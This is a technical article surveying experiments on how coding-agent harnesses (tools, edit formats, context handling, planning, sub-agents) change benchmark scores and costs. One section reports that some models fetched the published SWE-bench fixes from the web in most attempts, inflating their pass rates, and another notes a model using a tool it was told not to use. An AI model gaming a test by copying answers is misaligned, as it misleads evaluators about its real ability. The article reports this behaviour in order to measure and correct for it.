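OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (90% interval: 7 to 23). It led in both runs, but the 14-point lead was the largest of 21 differences on the hard tasks, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. On the other 447 tasks, OpenCode's lead with this model was under 2 points.

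The choice of models affected the study's conclusion. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes an earlier version of the study with five models in all three harnesses, where OpenCode's loss was the only harness effect distinguishable from noise. Liu and Han then added DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode had a large gain as well as a large loss.

### Why costs differ more than scores

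The effect of a harness on cost also depends on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 3.2 times as much as the cheapest in one run and 4.0 times as much in the next. With Claude Opus 5.5, the ratio was 1.08.

Each request to the model contains the preamble (the system prompt and tool descriptions) and the history so far. If the first request has *P* tokens and each step adds *g* tokens to the history, the total input over *S* steps is roughly

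$$T \approx PS + \tfrac{1}{2}gS^2$$

The preamble's contribution grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the history's contribution grows with the square of the number of steps. This ignores compaction, which Claude Code used in 8 of its 45 attempts with GLM-5.3-Flash.

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble, tokens | 16,600 | 800 | 7,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash: steps per task | 88 | 80 | 55 |
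| GLM-5.3-Flash: input tokens per step | 75,300 | 45,900 | 35,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash: cost per task in each run, yuan | 1.81, 2.09 | 0.97, 1.06 | 0.56, 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash: steps per task | 104 | 141 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash: cost per task, yuan | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent take similar numbers of steps, but Claude Code costs more because it sends more input at each step. Its preamble accounts for about half of the gap in input per step. The rest comes from the history, which grows by 937 tokens a step in Claude Code and 648 in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han infer that Claude Code resends the model's earlier reasoning, because their reconstruction matches the measured token counts only if it does.

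With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the number of steps matters more. The preamble is smallest in mini-SWE-agent, and the history grows by 1,037 tokens a step, compared with 1,308 in Claude Code. But mini-SWE-agent takes 37 more steps, so by the formula, it uses the most input tokens, about 10.5 million per task compared with about 9 million for Claude Code.

Most of the input is cached text, for which GLM's provider charges 29% of the full price and DeepSeek's charges 3%. Swapping the two providers' prices changed the size of the cost gaps but not the order of the harnesses.

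Liu and Han ran GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code and OpenCode and found no detectable benefit from Claude Code's higher cost. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts at 4.28 yuan per solved task, and OpenCode succeeded in 36 of 90 at 1.36 yuan. The 95% interval for Claude Code's pass rate minus OpenCode's runs from −1 to +13 points, so Claude Code may have a useful advantage that 45 tasks are too few to confirm.

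### What 45 and 445 tasks can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a test finds a difference that really exists. Testers usually aim for 80%. If two setups attempt the same *n* tasks once each and disagree on a share *f* of them, the smallest true difference that a test at the usual 5% significance level finds 80% of the time is about

$$\Delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{f/n}$$

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power.

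In Liu and Han's first round of harness swaps, the disagreement rate *f* was 14%. Of the 447 tasks in the larger set, 445 could count towards the scores. For those tasks, the formula gives a detectable difference of 5.0 points, and Liu and Han's exact calculation gives 5.2. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's lower disagreement rate reduces the detectable difference to 3.7 points. Detecting a 2-point difference at a 14% disagreement rate would take about 2,700 tasks.

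For the 45 hard tasks, the formula gives nearly 16 points, which is impossible because harnesses that disagree on 14% of tasks can't differ by more than 14 points. At that rate, they would disagree on about six of the 45 tasks. If the harnesses were equally good, the chance that all six disagreements would favour the same one would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or 3%. With only five disagreements, it would be 6%, which isn't significant. Many runs produce fewer than six disagreements, so even the largest possible difference has only a 62% chance of reaching significance. A 13-point difference has about a 50% chance.

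The 8-point gap that Vats and Golev found on 50 tasks is well below what one run of that size can reliably detect.

Repeating the runs helps if the tester only wants to know which setup does better on those particular tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of each setup this takes:

$$\text{runs} \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of one run's score. At the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each setup, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

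A comparison on a single task needs many more runs, because there are no other tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had three agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They combined each agent with two models and ran every pair 52 times. The score measured how well the finished program ranked late flights above punctual ones. The median standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest of the six pairs' average scores. When two pairs were compared using three runs each, the weaker pair came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

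Rerunning the same tasks can't show how the result would change with other tasks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou and Wen (2026) ran 16 models on 99 short programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. Unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval for a model's score on new problems of the same kind by 14% for the typical model and by 23% at most. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems.

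Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of tasks. This is compatible with Zhou and Wen's figures, which describe the score of one model. That score depends heavily on whether the set contains easy problems. Wang compared two models on the same questions, so an easy question raises both scores and largely cancels out of the difference between them. Reruns are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating the score of one.

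### Machines and time of day

A rerun normally uses the same machines as the original run, so it doesn't reveal an error that the machines cause every time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports results for one Claude model run in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each container exactly the recommended memory and processor time and stopped it the moment it used more. The loosest had no cap, and its pass rate was 6 percentage points higher than the strictest setting's (p < 0.01).

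The gain came partly from fewer infrastructure failures and partly from new methods that the extra resources allowed. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest setting to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, but the pass rate hardly changed, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between the triple allowance and no cap, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the pass rate rose by almost 4. Agents could now use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

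The size of a resource limit can change a comparison between models even when both have the same limit. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to fit a statistical model. Some language models start by installing a standard set of data-analysis packages, which exceeds a tight memory limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit, which gives them an advantage that a generous limit removes.

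The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.5 points across 227 tasks, each attempted ten times. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but they didn't measure this. If they are right, reruns made one after another on the same afternoon will have more similar pass rates than reruns on different days.

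AI21, an AI company, has collected a much larger set of more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs. Gorinova and colleagues cite these runs as evidence that random seeds and container resources affect pass rates. This is their reading of AI21's work, and they give no effect sizes, so it can't be used to check Anthropic's figures.

### One run each, three points apart

Suppose two models score 80% and 77% on SWE-bench Verified, each in one run and in the same harness. The published totals don't show on how many tasks they disagreed. Wang found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models is close to that of one model's score:

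$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap is 1.8 points, so the 95% interval for an observed gap of 3 points runs from −0.5 to +6.5. Two equally good models would show a gap of at least 3 points in either direction about 9% of the time. If the true gap were 3 points, the better model would score higher about 95% of the time, but the gap would be statistically significant only about 39% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence in favour of the first model.

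More runs would reduce the standard error, but only up to a point. A standard error of 1.8 points corresponds to the two models disagreeing on about 16% of tasks. If rerunning either model changes the outcome on 7% of tasks, as with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, run noise accounts for a little under half of the variance. Five runs of each model would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points, and further runs could not bring it below 1.3. With five runs and the same 3-point gap, the interval would be roughly 0.2 to 5.8 points. Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five attempts per task for its leaderboard, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026), but with only 89 tasks, the choice of tasks remains a large source of error.

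If the two models ran in different harnesses or on different machines, the interval is too narrow. Anthropic's engineers advise scepticism about any lead under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. In the experiments above, the choice between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent changed a model's score by up to 2 points on the larger task set, an unlucky pairing of model and harness lowered a score by 8 or 9, and machine resources changed scores by as much as 6. Rerunning the same setups would reproduce these differences, so a 3-point lead could appear every time and still not come from the model.

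## Experiments that change one part: tools, file editing and context

Swapping one whole harness for another can show that a score changes, but not whether the tools, the instructions or the way the harness handles a long history caused the change. To find the cause, an experimenter has to change one part and keep the rest the same.

Fan and colleagues did this with a harness they built, keeping the basic loop the same and varying the tools, the method of shortening the history, and whether the model kept a written plan. They tested Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

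Four models each ran with five ways of handling the history at four window sizes. One further setting removed the plan, and another removed every tool except the command line. Running these 22 settings for each model on two benchmarks gave 176 combinations. Each combination ran only once per task, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has just 89 tasks, so small differences on that benchmark mean little.

### Eight tools or only the command line

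In the standard setting, the model has the command line and separate tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files and for fetching web pages. In the restricted setting, it has only the command line. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two settings.

| Pass rate, % (cost per task) | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, command line | Terminal-Bench 2.1, all tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, command line |
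|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 ($0.09) | 10.2* ($0.03) | 13.5 ($0.14) | 3.4* ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 ($0.34) | 42.4 ($0.35) | 28.1 ($0.28) | 23.6 ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 ($2.33) | 69.4* ($1.11) | 44.9 ($2.43) | 50.6 ($1.70) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 ($3.14) | 45.4* ($1.72) | 37.1 ($2.22) | 43.8 ($2.75) |

The smallest model lost more than half its successes, mainly because it kept calling tools it no longer had. The harness couldn't carry out those calls, and 66% of the model's Terminal-Bench runs ended after such a call. The average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. Some of this loss may come from how the harness handles an unknown tool. A harness that returned an error and let the model continue might have saved some of these runs.

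The largest Nemotron did better with only the command line, and on SWE-bench Verified it cost about half as much to run. It made 32% fewer calls there because it combined several operations in one command. Its edits also became larger, with the median size of the largest edit in a run rising from 18 lines to 54.

Mistral Medium 3.5 is about as good as the largest Nemotron on SWE-bench Verified when both have all the tools, but it scored 23 points lower without the special tools. A third of its runs then ended without editing any file, compared with 1% when it had them. On Terminal-Bench, it scored 7 points higher without them, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. With all the tools available, Mistral used the command line for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40% on SWE-bench Verified. Whether a model needs special tools therefore depends on its habits and the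 task as well as its general ability.

Fan and colleagues report that the command line is much cheaper for models that handle it well, but their figures don't support their claim that this is true "especially on command-line-centric tasks". With the command line, the largest Nemotron's cost fell by 52% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 30% on Terminal-Bench, where Mistral's cost rose by 24%.

The comparison also changes more than the list of tools. With only the command line, the model gets different instructions, and the harness no longer checks Python files after each edit. Fan and colleagues therefore attribute the result to the whole interface.

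Removing tools affected a stronger model in a commercial harness much less. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on their 45 hard tasks. It solved 36, 35 and 35 in three normal runs, 36 and 37 in two runs without the file-editing tools, and 34 in one run without the command line. Without the command line, the model couldn't run the project's tests or any other code, and it wrote about twice as much reasoning as usual, perhaps because it had to work out what the code would do. Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out a loss of several points, but a loss as large as Mistral's would have meant solving about ten fewer tasks.

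*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) replaced all the agent's tools with a single one that runs Python or shell code and keeps the session open between calls. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI on 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 computation tasks, with three runs of each. The table compares this restriction with the cheaper of two alternatives: the default tools, or a version that could edit files only through the command line.

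| Effect of allowing only code execution | Pass rate, points | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, computation | 0.0 | −24.6%* |
| GPT-5.5, computation | +2.5 | −6.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench | −1.7 | +14.4% |
| GPT-5.5, SWE-bench | +0.3 | −19.9%* |

None of the differences in pass rate was significant. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4.6 had to write a script for every file edit and produced 40% more output. GPT-5.5 saved input tokens because one script could replace several calls and print only the lines it needed. Codex CLI has no switch to turn off its patch tool, so Yang and colleagues told the model not to use it. In the runs they checked, the model used the tool 4 times, compared with 344 times under the default settings.

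Yang and colleagues contrast this with SWE-agent's 2024 result, in which special commands scored 10.7 points higher than a plain shell. This contrast and the results for the smallest Nemotron and Mistral suggest that special tools raise scores mainly for models that use the command line badly on the given task. For other models, the choice of tools affects cost more than success.

### How a correct fix becomes a failed edit

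To edit a file, a model has to describe the change in a format the harness can apply. The common formats fail in different ways.

| Format | What the model writes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-string replacement (Claude Code) | The old text and the new text | The old text doesn't match exactly or occurs more than once |
| Patch (Codex CLI) | Lines to remove and add, with some surrounding lines | The surrounding lines or the patch's own markers are wrong |
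| Line range | Line numbers and the new text | The file has changed, so the numbers point to other lines |
| Whole file | The complete new file | The output is long, and the model may drop or alter other lines |

Suppose a program contains the line "if count > limit" and the correct fix is to replace ">" with ">=". The model proposes this change but quotes the line with two spaces of indentation instead of four. A harness that uses exact-string replacement finds no match and rejects the edit. The model can read the file again and retry, but this uses up steps and tokens. If it runs out of either, the task fails even though the model had found the fix.

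Text replacement can fail even when the model quotes the line correctly. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) wrote 97 known correct edits in several formats. Text replacement failed on 11 of them, always because the quoted text occurred in more than one place. A standard patch format worked for all 97 but needed 43% more tokens.

The model can see when an edit is rejected, but a harness that accepts approximate matches can put a change in the wrong place without warning. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that such matching misplaced 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits that changed several places at once, while exact replacement and patches misplaced none. The read-before-edit rule in Fan and colleagues' harness also guards against edits based on outdated text, because the harness detects whether the file has changed since the model read it.

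Models also differ in which formats they can write. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, 2026) tested this in oh-my-pi, a harness Bölük maintains, using OpenAI's patch format, exact-string replacement and a new format called hashline. Hashline labels each line of a file with its number and a short code computed from its content. To edit lines, the model gives their labels and doesn't have to quote their text. If a line has changed since the model read it, the code should no longer match, in which case the harness rejects the edit.

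Each of the 180 tasks used a file from React, a popular JavaScript library, with a small bug added, such as a reversed condition or a missing check. The model received a description of the bug and had to restore the file. Every model attempted each task three times in each format. The number of models is 15 in the title but 16 in the text.

Patches were the worst format for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's 46.2%. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of tasks with patches and 68.3% with hashline, so a test that used only patches would have greatly underestimated its ability to fix bugs.

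Gains this large are unlikely on an ordinary benchmark. The sample task names the file and the function and explains what is missing, so the model has little to do except make the edit. Grading compares the result with the original file, which can reject a different but valid fix. The most striking figure also uses as its baseline a format that OpenAI designed for its own models. For Gemini 3 Flash, Bölük reports a gain of only 5 points over the best existing method.

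A smaller test did not reproduce hashline's advantage over exact-string replacement. In *Hashline vs Replace*, the developer nwyin tried both formats with three models on 20 tasks each in Python, TypeScript and Rust. Overall, the models solved 79% of the tasks with replacement and 76% with hashline. In Python, replacement led by 15 percentage points, or 9 of 60 attempts. But the hashline results came from earlier runs, and each model attempted each task only once per format, so even this gap is weak evidence. nwyin suspects that Bölük's harness helped by reporting code errors after edits, which the smaller test didn't do.

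nwyin then examined 20 failed replacements. About 8 included line numbers in the quoted text, probably because the model had copied them from the display of the file. A different display might have prevented these failures. In another 11 or so, the model quoted text that wasn't in the file at all. There the format exposed a mistake about the code, and a more tolerant format might only have hidden it.

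It is hard to tell how many tasks models fail because of the edit format. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found more failed text matches in unsuccessful runs and among weaker models, but a model that has misunderstood the code will also quote it wrongly. When models can retry, a poor format may mostly add cost. In *CODESTRUCT* (2026), removing a specialised editing tool lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.4 points and raised its cost by 38.7%.

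Some harnesses choose an edit format to suit the model. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the open-source harness Aider has 13 modes, most of them edit formats, and uses its records about each model to choose one. Two models run in Aider with default settings may therefore edit files differently.

### Access to the published fix

SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the real fix is usually on the web. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched it in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), while the Claude models fetched it in 4 of 445.

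DeepSeek and Qwen passed 96% of the tasks on which they had fetched the fix and 71% of those on which they hadn't used the network. Copying may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty. If it did, web access would have raised these models' average score by about 18 points and left Claude's almost unchanged, so giving every model the same web access would have made the comparison less fair.

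Liu and Han discarded the results and blocked the network instead of relying on an instruction in the prompt. Fan and colleagues left out web search for the same reason, but their standard tools can still fetch a page if the model supplies the address. Some models may be able to supply it, since 152 of the 312 lookups included the number of the task's own problem report or proposed fix.

### Keeping the history within the window

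Fan and colleagues compared five ways of handling a growing history:

- The harness keeps everything, and the run ends with an error when the window is full.
- It replaces old tool outputs with short placeholders.
- It does the same but stores the originals, which the model can call up again.
- It has the model summarise older parts of the conversation.
- It combines these methods, using placeholders once the history reaches 60% of the usable window and a summary if it still exceeds 85%.

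The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, first with no context management and then with the combined method.

| Window, tokens | Nemotron-3 30B | Nemotron-3 120B | Nemotron-3 550B | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9.4 → 21.2 | 11.4 → 42.2 | 6.4 → 55.6 | 12.6 → 63.8 |
| 64,000 | 20.8 → 25.8 | 34.0 → 41.8 | 29.4 → 63.4 | 52.8 → 66.0 |
| 96,000 | 24.0 → 24.8 | 39.6 → 43.4 | 51.0 → 66.8 | 66.2 → 68.6 |
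| 128,000 | 24.8 → 25.2 | 40.2 → 44.0 | 59.8 → 65.8 | 67.4 → 68.6 |

With the smallest window and no context management, 79% of runs overflowed on average, and the largest Nemotron scored below the smallest. The larger model normally takes more turns, so it was more likely to fill the window before finishing. With a 128,000-token window, only 9% of runs overflowed. Context management still added 6 points for the largest Nemotron but almost nothing for the smallest Nemotron or Mistral.

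The four methods of shortening the history had similar pass rates, but their costs differed. At 32,000 tokens, the largest Nemotron cost $2.57 per task with placeholders alone and $1.45 with the combined method, which kept the history shorter. Storing the originals made little difference, because models rarely retrieved them. The real savings may differ, since Fan and colleagues list a single price for input and no discount for cached text. A provider's cache can reuse a prompt only up to the first change, so rewriting old messages loses some of that discount.

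*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports a large effect from a simpler method. One version of the harness kept the whole history and stopped when the context window was full. The other started shortening old tool outputs when the window was half full, leaving the latest four complete and cutting older ones more heavily. This version also warned the model when it repeated itself and prevented a few predictable problems with commands.

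| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, tasks solved | Window, tokens | Full history | Changed harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 316 tasks | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| | 262,144 | 101 | 99 |

With the full history, the model solved 59 fewer SWE-bench Verified tasks when its context window shrank from 262,144 to 20,480 tokens. The changed harness recovered 29 of those 59. In the widest window, the two versions solved almost the same number of tasks, although the 95% interval includes differences of about 5 points either way. On a third benchmark, FeatureBench, the changed harness raised the average share of required tests passed from 24% to 31% even in the widest window, but the number of complete solutions stayed at 5 of 183.

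Because Lewis changed several things together, the experiment can't measure how much each contributed. The warnings and command fixes were also active in the largest window but didn't raise the number of solved tasks there. Most of the gain in the smallest window probably came from shortening the history, unless the other changes help only when the window is small.

Each version attempted each task only once, but random variation between runs can't plausibly explain the result in the smallest window, where 34 tasks passed only in the changed harness and 5 only in the other. The changed harness also took about twice as many turns in total, because the runs with the full history often stopped early. Lewis developed the settings partly on tasks from the same benchmarks, so the gain may be somewhat larger than it would be on new tasks.

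The same package helped three other models in the smallest window. Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25. Qwen3.8's lead over Devstral shrank from ten tasks to one.

Overflow matters much less at the window sizes testers normally use. In Liu and Han's experiment, mini-SWE-agent, which has no context management, ran Qwen3.8-27B with a 131,000-token window. It overflowed on 11 of the 45 hard tasks, but the other harnesses solved only 3 of those. It lost 18 of the other 447 tasks to overflow, and another harness solved 6 of those. Solving all nine of these tasks would have raised mini-SWE-agent's score by 7 points on the hard tasks and 1 point on the others.

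### A written plan

With planning on, Fan and colleagues' harness prompts the model to write a plan before it acts, gives it a tool for updating the plan, and includes the current plan in every request. The table shows results without and then with planning, using a 128,000-token context window and the combined method for handling the history.

| | SWE-bench Verified, % | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench 2.1, % | Cost per task |
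|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6 → 25.2* | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0 → 13.5 | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6 → 44.0 | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1 → 28.1 | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8 → 65.8 | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1 → 44.9 | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0 → 68.6 | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3 → 37.1 | $3.71 → $2.22 |

The smallest model tended to give up too soon. Without a plan, half of its SWE-bench runs ended within 5 turns, and 69% ended before it had edited anything. Planning raised the median to 40 turns and cut the share without an edit to 28%. The plan may have helped mostly by keeping the model working. A simple instruction to continue might do the same, but the experiment didn't include one.

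The two strongest models had the opposite problem on SWE-bench. Without a plan, they usually reached an edit but then spent many turns checking it. With a plan, the largest Nemotron's median run fell from 108 turns to 74, mostly because it checked its edits less. Its cost fell by 30%, and its pass rate fell by 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

### How settings change the gap between two models

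Fan and colleagues' results also show how much these parts can affect a comparison of models. The table gives Mistral Medium 3.5's lead over the largest Nemotron on SWE-bench Verified, and within each row both models have the same settings.

| Setting | Mistral's lead, points |
|---|---|
| All tools, plan, combined context management, 128,000 tokens | +2.8 |
| The same without a plan | +1.2 |
| The same with only the command line | −24.0 |
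| The same with a 32,000-token window | +8.2 |
| No context management, 128,000 tokens | +7.6 |
| No context management, 64,000 tokens | +23.4 |

The harness effect cancels in every row, so apart from noise, the lead changes only because of interaction between model and harness. Planning hardly matters for this pair, because neither model needs it to reach an edit. Context management matters when the window is small enough that one model fills it much more often than the other. The choice of tools matters most, because only one of the models works well through the command line on these tasks.

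These parts may also affect one another. Fan and colleagues tested planning and tools only with the largest context window and the combined method, so their effects could differ with a smaller window. Liu and Han may have found such an interaction when they turned off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning on the hard tasks. Its pass rate fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode, though the rise is small enough to be noise.

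The evidence suggests that these changes affect success less when a model is strong and has plenty of context. Opus 5, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 kept nearly the same pass rates when they lost familiar tools, although the cost sometimes changed by 20% or more. But Mistral's 23-point loss shows that a high score in one interface doesn't guarantee a high score in another. Testers can check for such problems by counting rejected edits, calls to missing tools, full context windows and visits to the published fix in the run logs. If one model has many more of these than another, the gap between their scores partly reflects the setup.

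## Sub-agents and the problem of equal budgets

Sub-agents are harder to test than a file editor or a written plan because allowing them also changes how much work the model can do. Each sub-agent starts with an empty context window and makes its own model calls, and several can work at the same time. The main agent usually sees only their short reports, which can leave out details it needs.

A sub-agent may also run on a different model, in which case the score reflects the work of both models. *Delegent* (2026) describes a harness in which an expensive main model leaves investigation and testing to sub-agents on a small, cheap one. The main model's instructions are to ask for reports of at most 150 words, with file paths, line numbers and exact error messages, and to check any fact that its fix depends on, since the reports can be wrong.

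### Who decides to delegate

Some harnesses always delegate. Triframe, METR's harness with an adviser and raters, uses extra sessions in every step. More often, the model decides whether to delegate. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, Codex CLI gives the model tools to start a sub-agent, send it input, wait for it and close it. OpenCode offers sub-agents with fixed roles, such as planning or exploring, and limits the tools available to each role. Gemini CLI runs each sub-agent in a separate loop with its own turn limit and deadline. A tester can also switch delegation off.

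Models differ greatly in how often they delegate. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes questions about large codebases, which suit sub-agents. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 started at least one sub-agent in 96.5% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 98.9%. In Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 1.1% and Gemini 3 Flash in 0.3%. Each company's models ran in its own harness, so the difference could come from the models or from how the harnesses present the sub-agent tool.

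*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared three models within Claude Code, all with the same permission to delegate. Claude Opus 5.5 started sub-agents on both hard tasks, while Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 never did. In Codex, the default instructions forbid sub-agents unless the user permits them, so one sentence in the prompt can change the number of sessions in a run from one to ten.

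### One agent against several

Lyu and colleagues also ran the most detailed controlled comparison, in Codex. The agents had to build whole programs, and the score was the share of hidden tests the result passed. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo gives the agent a written description of a Python library, while ProgramBench also gives it a working copy of the original program to run and imitate. Either one agent worked alone, or a main agent could use up to 20 sub-agents at once. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the main agent delegated in every run where it could, typically to 7 to 10 sub-agents.

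| Benchmark and model | Score alone, % | Score with sub-agents, % | Cost alone | Cost with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 70.6 | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Sub-agents raised the score by 1.2 to 4.7 points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. Some of the gain may be noise, because two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. With one run per task with sub-agents and one without, that variation gives the average difference over 30 tasks a standard error of about 1.6 points. More than half of the 4.7-point gain came from a single program, on which the lone agent scored 13.0% and the group scored 87.7%.

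At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the group. After spending $3 on NL2Repo, the single agent averaged 67.1% and the group 31.5%. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent scored 67.6% at $3 and the group scored zero, because a program can't pass any tests until the main agent has connected its parts, and the group had spent more than $3 by then.

But the result depends on the size of the budget. The lone agent usually stopped on its own after spending a few dollars, so it couldn't benefit from a larger budget. If the budget is large enough for both to finish, the group has the small lead shown in the table.

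To remove this difference, Lyu and colleagues made both setups keep working on three hard tasks until time ran out. At equal cost, the group did clearly better on a program that displays differences between files and worse on a compiler. On the third task, the gap was within the variation between reruns. Only the group had instructions to divide the work into modules, but in a check on the first task, these explained at most a quarter of its lead after four hours.

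Some of the benefit doesn't require sub-agents. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, sub-agents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points and its cost by 275%. Telling a lone agent, in one sentence, to try out the original program's whole interface before writing code raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. Without that instruction, lone agents stopped as soon as their own narrow checks passed. The median gain from the instruction was only 1.3 points, so the average depended on a few tasks. The instruction also did little for the two newer models.

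A single agent can also start again with an empty context window. Lyu and colleagues cleared a lone agent's conversation every three hours and let it continue from the code it had written. In all six comparisons, this agent made faster progress in the first hour than one that kept its conversation, but it finished clearly higher in only one.

Dividing the work can also cause new errors. In one run, a main agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the Lua language and gave each of nine standard libraries to a sub-agent. An agent working alone produced a version that passed 76 tests the divided version failed. Of those tests, 69 needed the core to be connected to two of the libraries, and no agent in the divided run had built that connection.

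When this study used a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for the sub-agents, the group scored about 2 points below the lone agent on both benchmarks and still cost more. This doesn't rule out savings from *Delegent*'s arrangement, where the small model only investigates and tests and the main model makes all the code changes.

Letting the models delegate also changed the gap between them, even though they ran in the same version of Codex. On the 16 hard tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 17.1 points when both worked alone to 11.1 when both could delegate. On the 30 random ProgramBench tasks, its lead grew from 3.3 points to 6.8, mostly because of the one program with the extreme result.

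Lyu and colleagues conclude from the 16 tasks that newer models gain less from sub-agents. But on the ten hard tasks in the random set, all among those 16, the median gain rose from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The trend therefore depends on which hard tasks the average includes.

### Required delegation and added specialists

*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) forces delegation by giving the lead agent no tools, so it must pass all the work to specialists, each responsible for one kind of object, such as emails or database records. The paper compares a pool containing only the specialists a task needs with a larger pool. Codex with GPT-5 went from 6.5% to 8.8% on 148 business tasks and from 5.3% to 4.2% on 63 tasks from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. Both changes are within the reported variation between runs.

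Ke and colleagues retested old tasks after adding specialists, because an average can hide losses on tasks the agent could already do. The project page, Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, gives the largest loss as 34.7%, on Agents' Last Exam, while the paper's overview gives a 46.4% drop for added specialists. Both figures are relative losses, not percentage points. A pass rate of 5.3% on 63 tasks is about three solved tasks, so a few tasks can produce a large relative loss.

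Having to delegate may matter more than the number of specialists. In another part of the benchmark, Codex ran the same model as a single agent on 148 business tasks from the same source and passed 18.9%. It used 31 million tokens, compared with 587 million when it had to go through specialists. The comparison is rough because the single-agent part tests the use of written procedures, and the tasks may not be identical.

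Figures from Morph suggest a smaller effect from adding one optional sub-agent. Morph sells WarpGrep, a sub-agent that searches code, so it has a commercial interest in the results. In its figures for SWE-bench Pro, which Zhang and colleagues cite in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, adding WarpGrep raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points and reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

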